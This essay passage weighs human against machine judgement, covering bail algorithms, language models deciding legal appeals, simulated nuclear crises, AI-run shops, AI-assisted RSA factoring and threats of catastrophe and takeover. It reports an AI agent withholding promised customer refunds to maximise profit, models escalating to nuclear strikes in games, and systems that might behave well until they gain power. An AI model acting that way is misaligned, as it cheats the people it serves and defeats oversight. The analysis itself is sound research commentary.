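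People making a decision mostly need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen under each option. These forecasts are harder to score because only one option is taken, and the outcome of the other stays unknown. When a judge jails a defendant, for example, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would disregard the equation, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare. Defenders of human judgement often say that people must make the final decision for this reason.

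They are right that such facts exist, but people also see exceptions where there aren't any. Suppose a formula is right in 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and ten of its mistakes come from a fact that only a person could notice. A judge who overrides the formula in those ten cases gains ten right answers. If she also overrides it in 40 ordinary cases, she turns about 32 right answers into wrong ones and 8 wrong answers into right ones, and ends up with 14 fewer right answers than the formula alone. With ten real exceptions, she does better than the formula only if she overrides it in no more than about 16 ordinary cases.

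In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how well bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge didn't look inaccurate merely for being lenient. On average, the overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin flip.

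The other 10% beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and used the information in the file in much the same way, but differed in their use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial.

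A defender of premise 4 can fairly say that the judgement of that 10% adds something a formula lacks. But most bail judges don't have this ability, so the job evidently doesn't require it. Some of what the better judges noticed could also go into a written note. The algorithm couldn't have used such a note, because it worked from fixed inputs, but a language model could read that a defendant had just started treatment for addiction, or that a professor had broken his leg. Researchers would have to test, in the same way, whether the model would give that fact the right weight.

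People also find it easier to forgive their own mistakes than a formula's. Dawes recalls a veterans' hospital that used a formula to tell neurosis from psychosis. The formula had outperformed the clinicians at this, but the hospital stopped using it because it made obvious errors.

### Where counting stops helping

Statistical formulas and human judges can both predict poorly. A dean once told Dawes that a formula's correlation of 0.4 with outcomes was no great improvement on the admissions committee's 0.2, because "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming the remaining variation in outcomes could be predicted at all.

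The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and many colleagues published in 2020, suggests that more data and more complex models often improve predictions very little. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on some 4,200 American families, collected from a child's birth to the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Many used machine learning. The best entries explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other outcomes. They barely improved on a simple model with four variables, three describing the mother at the child's birth and one an earlier measure related to the outcome.

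A sample of 4,200 families is tiny by the standards of language models, and a larger one might have helped. But much of what happens to a teenager may depend on events after age nine that nobody could have recorded in advance. This counts against the hope that enough data and computing will make every outcome predictable, but it gives no reason to think that an experienced caseworker would have done better.

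These successes depend on somebody finding out the outcome, and on the outcome being a fair measure of what the decision is for. A bail algorithm that predicts missed court dates doesn't measure what a month in jail does to a defendant's children. The decision can also help cause the predicted outcome. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a poor tip from certain customers, neglects them and gets the poor tip, so his predictions would look accurate.

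The setting also has to stay much the same. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* describes a later tool that scores each defendant out of 25 based on eight factors. While researchers were preparing it, the state passed a law requiring judges to release almost everyone charged with a misdemeanour or a nonviolent felony. The formula could not detect this change, so the researchers had to notice it and check whether predictions based on the old system still held under the new one. The predictions held after slight adjustments.

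The last condition is a large number of similar cases, both to build the formula and to test it. Language models have made the first need less strict, since they can forecast a ceasefire without data on a thousand similar ones. But it still takes hundreds of scored questions to tell whether a forecaster is skilled or lucky.

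## Rare and contested decisions in courts, command and management

Premise 4 looks strongest for decisions that are rare or have no agreed right answer. No president has faced hundreds of nuclear crises, and nobody can score an appeal judge's reading of a vague statute when lawyers disagree about its meaning. Most of the evidence on how well machines make such decisions comes from experiments that put a language model in the place of a judge, a national leader or a shopkeeper.

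### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

Most US federal judges use AI for some of their work. In a survey described in Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, 30% of the judges who use AI use it mostly for legal research, and under 5% use it mostly to inform or make decisions. Researchers have used cases from experiments on human judges to find out how a model would decide a case by itself.

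In one of these, the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 federal judges an hour to decide an appeal based on a real one at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding atrocities committed by an army he had supplied. The main legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that his help was "specifically directed" at the crimes.

Spamann and Klöhn gave half the judges an earlier ruling, or precedent, that supported the conviction, and gave the other half one that supported overturning it. They also described the general as either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Judges in such an appeal should weigh the precedent and disregard the defendant's later conduct.

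In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The model worked from a summary of the trial judgment because the full text was too long for it. The table shows by how many percentage points each factor changed the chance of upholding the conviction. It also includes results from 91 law students who had decided the same case in a later experiment.

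| | Precedent supports overturning | Defendant is unsympathetic |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | +15 | +35 |
| Law students | −32 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | −22 | −6 |

The judges' 15-point difference is in the wrong direction, but with so few judges that could easily be chance. Sympathy affected them strongly enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic general. GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, while most of the judges overturned it. Yet none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three of them gave reasons that supported the opposite decision, which GPT-4o never did.

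Posner and Saran called GPT-4o "a formalist judge, not a human judge". Formalists think judges should apply the law as it stands. Legal realists think judges also respond to fairness and consequences, whatever they write in their opinions, and many think they should. Posner and Saran tried and failed to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. Even when they prompted it to take a realist approach, it upheld the conviction every time and gave reasons why the precedent was good policy.

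The published version, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), reports 14 more runs of the experiment, mostly with newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro. In 12 of those runs, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Sympathy moved the model in the same direction as the judges in only three runs.

War crimes cases are also an unusual test of everyday judging, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated a different experiment, in which 61 federal judges had decided a dispute about a car accident. A passenger had suffered severe injuries, and a court had valued her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law let her collect all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The law that applied depended on where the case was heard. Courts in Wyoming use the law of the state where the accident happened. Courts in South Dakota use the law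 of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers of the experiment took to be the state where both parties lived.

In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the state that the designers counted as correct. The judges did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, GPT-4o 90%, and the two weakest models 50%.

Whether this makes GPT-5 the better judge depends on why the judges ruled as they did in the other 48% of cases. Some made mistakes, such as misidentifying the passenger's home state. But they also seem to have avoided the cap. Only 31% applied it, although the designers considered it the correct answer in 46% of their cases, and they avoided it more in South Dakota, where the law gave them more discretion. Posner and Saran suggest that many found it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation.

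A formalist would object that legislatures decide whether to cap damages, and that an injured passenger's compensation shouldn't depend on which judge hears her case. A realist would reply that people put up with the law partly because judges bend it where it works badly. The realist has good evidence in the Kansas Supreme Court's decision to strike down the cap in 2019, after the judges took part in the experiment in 2017 and 2018. The court ruled that the cap infringed the right to a jury trial, which wasn't an issue in the experiment, but the judges' discomfort with the cap was clearly not eccentric.

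The machine did better in the war crimes case, because a defendant who mocks the court is entitled to the same law as one who apologises to it. Posner and Saran note the possible argument that a general's remorse after a war is some evidence of his intentions during it, but that inference is weak.

Posner and Saran still lean towards thinking GPT-4o was the worse judge, because it decided like the students and hardly anyone wants students as judges. This argument is weak, because students would make poor judges for many reasons, such as never having run a trial, and could still be better than professionals at ignoring irrelevant facts about a defendant. Posner and Saran also concede that "we may not be able to know" who decided better.

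GPT-5's perfect score is less impressive in the South Dakota cases than in the Wyoming ones. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota law requires the answer the designers counted as correct. If the law leaves the choice open, the score shows mainly that GPT-5 makes the same choice every time. Judges who disagree about an open question at least give higher courts different answers to compare. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that in close calls he wants a person to "flip the coin", so that others can argue about the result. He was talking about who should be responsible for such decisions, and a more accurate model wouldn't change his mind.

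### Simulated nuclear crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models could still shape the advice leaders receive, so researchers have been testing them on imaginary crises.

The early results, from 2024, were alarming. Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, act as decision-makers for rival countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at the start, and most occasionally made a sudden violent or nuclear move. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

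In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously, and the possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

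In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and the software's accident simulation turned it into all-out war. No model ever took any of the eight available actions that gave something up to the opponent, even when it was losing.

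In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and never beat another model. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its matches against the other models. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was the safe choice.

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. They varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to each model five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Recommendations to *threaten* their use were much more common, reaching 22% for one model.

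A rate under 2% seems hard to reconcile with Payne's 95%, but they measure different things. An average game of Payne's contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had a separate 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.98^31 = 47%

The rest of the difference probably comes from how Payne set up the games. The two sides fought over territory, and every game ended with a winner. The instructions described one leader as willing to take risks, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again.

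The models look milder still in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), which compared six models with people in four simulations of real-world crises. The models chose much as people had in the early rounds, but their choices drifted away from people's in later ones. They mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation.

The results on consistency are the most worrying if models are to advise officials. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. An official who asks once can't tell whether the model would give the same answer again. Consistent models aren't necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight and also the most likely to recommend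 a nuclear strike.

The models were also about three times as likely to recommend a nuclear threat or strike to North Korea as to the United States. This could be a bias from training, or it could be sensible, since countries have different policies on when to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues don't try to say which, because the scenarios have no correct answers and no human experts answered them for comparison.

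Payne's games had no human players either, so they can't show that people would have done better. He suggests that the models may lack the fear that held back Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That would support Brian Cantwell Smith's claim that judgement requires caring about the result. But Payne also points out that history contains only crises that ended without nuclear war, so people's restraint may be weaker than it looks. A model might also behave differently outside a game, if it had good reason to think the missiles were real. All the models in these studies are older than the leading ones of December 2026.

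### Running a shop

Business usually gives faster feedback than war, because a shopkeeper can see every week whether she is making money. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers and suppliers. It was good at finding suppliers for odd requests, but it lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and let employees talk it into discounts.

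By the end of that year, with newer models, better record-keeping tools and a second agent as its manager, the shop had mostly stopped losing money. People could still fool it easily. It came close to signing a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who had a version of it in their newsroom, persuaded it to give its stock away.

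Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending machine business called Vending-Bench. In the first edition, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson described in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than the one person who tried the task, but some of its runs failed. In one, it concluded the business had failed, then tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. A later edition covers a simulated year and starts the model with $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model.

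The model raised its balance partly by promising customers refunds and not paying them. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and by that measure it had become a better manager. In a real business, cheated customers complain or stay away, but a simulation may not include those reactions. The higher balance is therefore good evidence that the model could keep a business going for a year, but weak evidence that anyone should put it in charge of one.

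These experiments also consist mostly of small, repeated decisions. A manager who prices a drink badly can learn from the mistake within days. But a manager may decide only once in a career whether to close a factory or sell the company, and how well a model stocks a vending machine is weak evidence of how it would make that decision.

### How machines might learn judgement

Even a long run of bad results would support only the claim that models cannot yet make these decisions well. To argue that they never will, critics would also have to show that no kind of training could supply what the models lack. Developers and researchers have several ideas about what might supply it.

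One approach is to have experts list what a good answer must contain. For a sentencing decision, a panel of judges might assign two points for finding the right range of sentences and one for considering the defendant's age, and subtract three for relying on race. A second model scores each answer against the list, and reinforcement learning uses the total as its reward. This would extend the training that worked well in mathematics to tasks where no program can check the answer. It also draws on a strength of experts, since Dawes found that they are much better at picking out the factors that matter than at combining them.

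But experts may not write down what guides them. The judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy, so a model trained on their written reasons would probably not have learned to respond to it. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner calls this the "paradox of the official story", meaning that models learn how judges justify decisions in public, which may differ from how they make them. Leaving out a factor like sympathy may be an advantage, but leaving out an experienced judge's sense that a witness is lying is a serious problem. A list also covers only what its writers thought of, and a model trained to score well on it may learn to satisfy the marker without making good decisions, as can happen with any faulty verifier.

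Another idea is to let models learn on the job, as most people do. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever imagined releasing a system that was more like an eager student than a finished expert, and letting it learn each kind of work by doing it. This could supply knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which supplier always delivers late. Copies of a model could also pool their experience. If an emergency comes up once in every 1,000 years of work, most people would never see it, but 10,000 copies of a model would encounter it about ten times a year, and every copy could learn from all ten. Machines could end up with far more experience than any person in handling emergencies that are rare in one career but common worldwide, such as an unusual reaction to an anaesthetic.

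So far, agents learn on the job mainly by keeping notes. Changing a model's parameters every day could damage older skills, and the model in use would no longer be quite the one that was tested. Customers could also teach it bad habits, as Anthropic's employees might have done if the model running the shop had learned from its sales. Many jobs also provide little to learn from. A judge who sends someone to prison rarely finds out whether she was right. Pooling experience doesn't help with nuclear crises, because the world has had so few.

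Sutskever also described an internal signal of value. A model in ordinary reinforcement learning often gets no score until it has finished a long task. A *value function* estimates how well the task is going along the way. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows she has made a mistake without waiting for checkmate. Likewise, if a project goes wrong at step 50 of 1,000, a good value function can detect the mistake right away, so the model can change course and learn from it much sooner.

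Sutskever thinks emotions may do something like this for people. He mentioned a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. If Sutskever is right, a good value function might give machines some of what Smith meant by caring, at least as functionalists understand it.

A chess program can learn a value function from millions of finished games, but there is no comparable record of ceasefires to learn from. People got part of their value function from evolution, and it works badly in situations unlike those it evolved in. Hunger, for example, is a poor guide to how much to eat in a city full of cheap food. A value function trained on ordinary diplomacy might fail in a nuclear crisis for the same reason.

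Simulation could supply the missing experience. A model could be trained on thousands of simulated crises or bankruptcies and the results of each decision. Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators, though most of them will never face one, and this works because engineers know how an aircraft behaves when an engine stops.

Researchers know much less about how a government behaves after a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 lost when it held back and usually won when it escalated, so a model trained to win Payne's game would probably learn to escalate. That might be a terrible lesson or a fair reflection of how such crises work. Payne thinks simulations are useful only if researchers check them against what they know about how people reason, and they have very little to check against on nuclear war. The problem is milder with Claude Opus 4.6, which would have learned not to pay refunds if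 its profits had been the reward in training.

### Confirming judgement about rare events

Any of these methods might work without anyone being able to tell. Suppose one commander makes the right decision in 90% of crises and another in 80%, and you have one of them but don't know which. If your commander gets through four crises without a mistake, you have learned little, because the better commander had a 66% chance of doing that and the worse one 41%, which is a ratio of only 1.6. To raise the ratio to 20, your commander would need to get through 26 crises in a row without a mistake, and even the better one would have only a 6% chance of that.

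This also assumes that somebody can tell which decisions were right. A leader who backs down may have prevented a war or encouraged the next one, and historians can argue about which for decades.

The same difficulty applies to humanity's record as a whole. Eighty years without a nuclear attack does not prove that people can be trusted with nuclear weapons. If the chance of an attack had been 3.7% every year, there would have been about a 5% chance of getting through 80 years without one, so the record only just rules out a risk that high by the usual statistical standard. At that rate, the chance of an attack in the next 20 years would be 53%.

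People therefore hold these posts without proof that they are good at them. If this lack of proof showed that machines can never do the work, it would show the same about people. People trust a particular general for indirect reasons. She has a long record of ordinary decisions, and colleagues have watched her reason under pressure. They also have a fair idea of what would frighten or shame her, because much the same things would frighten or shame them.

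A model can have a long record of ordinary decisions too, but it is harder to predict from that record how the model will act in new situations. Generals also behave differently when time is short, but people have long experience of how other people change under pressure. GPT-5.2 was patient in open-ended games, and nobody would have guessed from that how differently it would play with a deadline.

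However, testers can put a model through the same crisis a thousand times, changing the country or the deadline each time and leaving it no memory of the earlier runs, which they could never do with a general. This can show that the model's decisions are unstable or depend on something that shouldn't matter, though not that they are right. Spamann and Klöhn showed as much about federal judges with only 31 judges, each deciding one case.

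Such tests will still miss some weaknesses, and a missed weakness can do more harm in a model than in a person. A general with poor judgement commands one army, but if several armies take advice from the same model, they may all get the same bad advice in the same crisis.

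## What the argument implies for catastrophic risk

Several armies acting on the same bad advice from a mediocre AI could start a war that none of them wanted. Yet many people take comfort in the idea that AI is useful but second-rate. People who accept most of the four premises draw three different conclusions about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of a nuclear war, or of people permanently losing control of their future. Some conclude that such systems can't be very dangerous. Others think the systems are dangerous because their judgement is weak. Still others think judgement hardly matters, because skills that a test can confirm are enough to cause a catastrophe.

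### Too limited to take over

The simplest reason for reassurance is that a takeover would be about the worst possible task for a system of this kind, because people would resist in ways nobody had prepared it for. Claude lost only computing time on its 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis, but a system that failed in its first takeover attempt would probably not get another. Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes another reason from the philosopher Margaret Boden, who said robots won't take over "because they couldn't care less".

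Boden's reason is weak, because a system can pursue a goal without caring about anything in Smith's sense. For example, the model that ran a simulated vending machine business withheld its customers' refunds because its instructions were to maximise its balance. The point about unfamiliar situations is better, but it applies only to catastrophes in which a machine has to outwit people, and smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people without any intelligence.

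In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger case for reassurance, which accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A very capable system has little power until people give it some, and organisations are slow to do that where mistakes could do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing.

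Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI systems to prove themselves in minor jobs before anyone trusts them with major ones. If someone told a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. They also don't think competition always rewards recklessness. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that AI couldn't escape these limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the system.

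The argument is weakest where it infers from a system's good behaviour in minor jobs that it will be safe in major ones. GPT-5.2, for example, showed restraint in simulated nuclear crises until it faced a deadline. A system might also behave well only until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers already test for it and can examine a model's internals. These methods may work, but safety then depends on the tests being good enough.

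They also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secrecy and unusual pressures. And they concede that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, which its maker's later bankruptcy would do little to make up for. They recommend avoiding such concentration and building resilience, the ability to limit damage when something goes wrong. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. So their reassurance depends partly on whether people follow their advice.

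### Trusted with the wrong job

In a passage that Mitchell quotes, Brian Cantwell Smith wrote that he was terrified that people would rely on these systems' reckoning in situations that require judgement, and that people impressed by reckoning would start to expect only reckoning from one another. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom Mitchell also quotes, put the first fear more bluntly: "I am far more afraid of machine stupidity than of machine intelligence."

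A system that is nearly always right is more dangerous in this way than one that is often wrong, because nobody would put an unreliable system in charge. Suppose a system handles 999 cases in 1,000 as well as an expert and gets the other one disastrously wrong. Its supervisor sees no errors for months and starts to skim its work. Junior staff no longer learn by handling ordinary cases, so fewer people can recognise an unusual one. Smith's second fear makes the first worse, since people who have stopped expecting judgement won't notice when it is missing. A New York lawyer who commented on Mitchell's essay says this is already happening in firms whose lawyers don't check for invented case references.

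People make disastrous mistakes too, so replacing them with a machine adds to the danger only if the machine does worse in the cases that matter, and simple formulas did better than most bail judges. A botched court filing is also far less serious than a catastrophe. Weak judgement becomes catastrophic if the position carries enormous power, such as command of nuclear weapons, or if the same mistake happens in a great many positions at once.

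### The same mistake in many places

Suppose 1,000 hospitals face an unfamiliar infection, and the doctors at each have a 1% chance of misreading it. If the hospitals decide independently, about ten will get it wrong, and almost certainly fewer than 30. The others can warn them and take some of their patients. If all 1,000 hospitals instead rely on one model with the same 1% chance of error, there is a 99% chance that none of them gets it wrong and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of mistakes is ten in both cases, so a hospital comparing accuracy figures would see no reason to prefer its doctors, even though the shared model could make every hospital fail at once.

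Researchers call this dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can do harm even if the shared system is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm may do better by switching to the more accurate algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet if both switch, their hires can be worse on average, because the second firm no longer independently assesses the applicants the first one passed over.

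*Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examines shared failures in commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, all the systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. When one system improved, it mostly improved on cases that another system already got right, so people whom every system failed gained little. This fits the correlated errors among language models, and means buying from different suppliers may not protect much against shared failures.

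None of this research is about catastrophes, but ordinary software has come closer to causing one. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. That failure was obvious because the computers stopped working. If a model made the same error of judgement in thousands of offices, people might mistake the matching answers for a consensus.

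One advantage of shared systems is that once somebody finds a mistake, the developer can correct every copy, whereas a bad habit can survive in a profession for decades. This helps when the mistake is found in time. The advantage has little to do with whether the system's intelligence is of a lower kind, because a superb system with one blind spot could also fail everywhere.

### Human control of weapons

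Governments have mostly promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, where one mistake might cause a catastrophe. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. For other weapons, a US defence directive revised in 2023 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not require a person to approve every strike.

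Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

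A person can also be involved in a decision without controlling it. An officer who has four minutes to approve a strike that a program recommends may have no realistic way to question the recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing about AI in general, warn that when a person has to approve every action, the person tends to become a rubber stamp, or the system loses out to a less safe one. The promises also cover only decisions, not the advice that leaders get from models. Both governments seem to share some of Smith's fear, but their promises wouldn't prevent what he feared.

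### Anything that can be tested

After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in a response that Mowshowitz quotes that the same methods would make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. His warning doesn't depend on anyone trusting a machine too much. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, so the company doesn't have a bomb, but it has already done most of the enrichment work and can do the rest with the same machines. It is disputed whether the methods behind the proof can likewise produce dangerous AI.

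On this view, a system without wisdom or general competence can still be dangerous if it is given a dangerous task, such as breaking codes, whose answers can be tested quickly, strictly and with little computation. In RSA, a widely used form of encryption, the public key contains a huge number, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the messages or forge signatures. Finding them is extremely hard, but a computer can check a guess almost instantly by multiplying, and the check never passes a wrong answer.

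Until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long, a record set in 2020. On 3 September, Eric Lu announced that he had factored one of 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). He works at Cognition and used its coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, in *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running at once.

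For the best publicly known method, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly in proportion to

e^(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the September record, or 900 GPU-years. A company with 10,000 chips could do that in about a month. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports Weis's view that many organisations with large data centres could now break such keys. But a 2,048-bit key, the usual size today, takes about 35 billion times as much work as the record, so a million chips would need roughly a million years. The September records were feats of engineering, but breaking keys that size would require new mathematics or a quantum computer.

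AI systems have begun to contribute to that mathematics. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit keys. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and are keeping their methods secret.

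*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Even so, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to newer encryption faster. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Newer encryption can't protect data they have already copied.

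So far, this episode fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. AI found dangerous weaknesses, its developers reported them, and institutions began to respond before any known disaster. But that response depended on who made the discovery. As Anthropic and OpenAI point out, American labs are not the only ones doing this research, and the next group to find the same weaknesses might use them.

A mathematical breakthrough can also be far from a usable attack. In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum computing attack on problems related to the newer encryption standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers judged that using it against the actual standards would take vastly more computation than known attacks, which are already far out of reach. They still recommended developing more systems based on different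 mathematics, even if those systems are somewhat less efficient. That is a sensible way to avoid relying on one kind of mathematics, and it would work against both human and machine attackers.

### Testing better ways to build AI

Yudkowsky's argument becomes much more serious if AI research itself can be tested, and much of it can. A program can measure how long a network takes to train or how well it predicts text. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many tasks of this sort, including one where agents reportedly beat the human record for training a small language model quickly. A program can even measure slow learning, the main reason for calling these systems low-level, by counting the examples a learner needs. Agents could therefore search for a learning method that needs fewer examples. If they found one, systems that fall short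 of a human mind might produce a successor that matches or exceeds one.

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could also do research that no program can score. They took the questions behind two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

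The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance, and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. They left more than half of the money unspent. These look like failures of judgement in the ordinary sense, and a second system made nearly all the same mistakes.

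Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The main system, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer among the best. But the agents had enough engineering skill, so better engineering alone might not have helped. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. They still take the automation of AI research seriously and plan to keep testing for it to give early warning.

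Agents might not need good judgement if they can afford to try bad ideas. Suppose one idea in 1,000 improves how a network learns. If a test on a small network costs $100, each success costs about $100,000, which is trivial for a large company. If only a full-sized training run costing $100 million can show whether an idea works, each success costs $100 billion, and somebody has to pick the ideas well. So the need for good judgement depends largely on how reliably small experiments predict what happens in large networks. Some results carry over, or developers would learn nothing from small runs, but an idea can work in a small network and fail in a large one.

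### Observations that would count against each view

People who hold the reassuring view disagree with Smith less about AI than about organisations. They assume that organisations will wait for proof before handing important decisions to AI, while Smith assumes that they won't.

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions will keep AI in check | Important posts change slowly, and trained people keep up with AI at forecasting and at persuading people to act against their own interests | Organisations quickly hand over important decisions without long trials, or AI clearly beats teams of trained people at either task |
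| Weak judgement is the danger | Trusted systems fail in unfamiliar situations, often in many places at once | Long use in important posts brings fewer disasters than human control did, and different systems make different mistakes |
| Testable skills are enough | AI becomes dangerous at testable tasks first, and progress in testable AI research then widens what it can do | Scores on testable research keep rising for years, but AI still learns slowly and can't do open-ended research |

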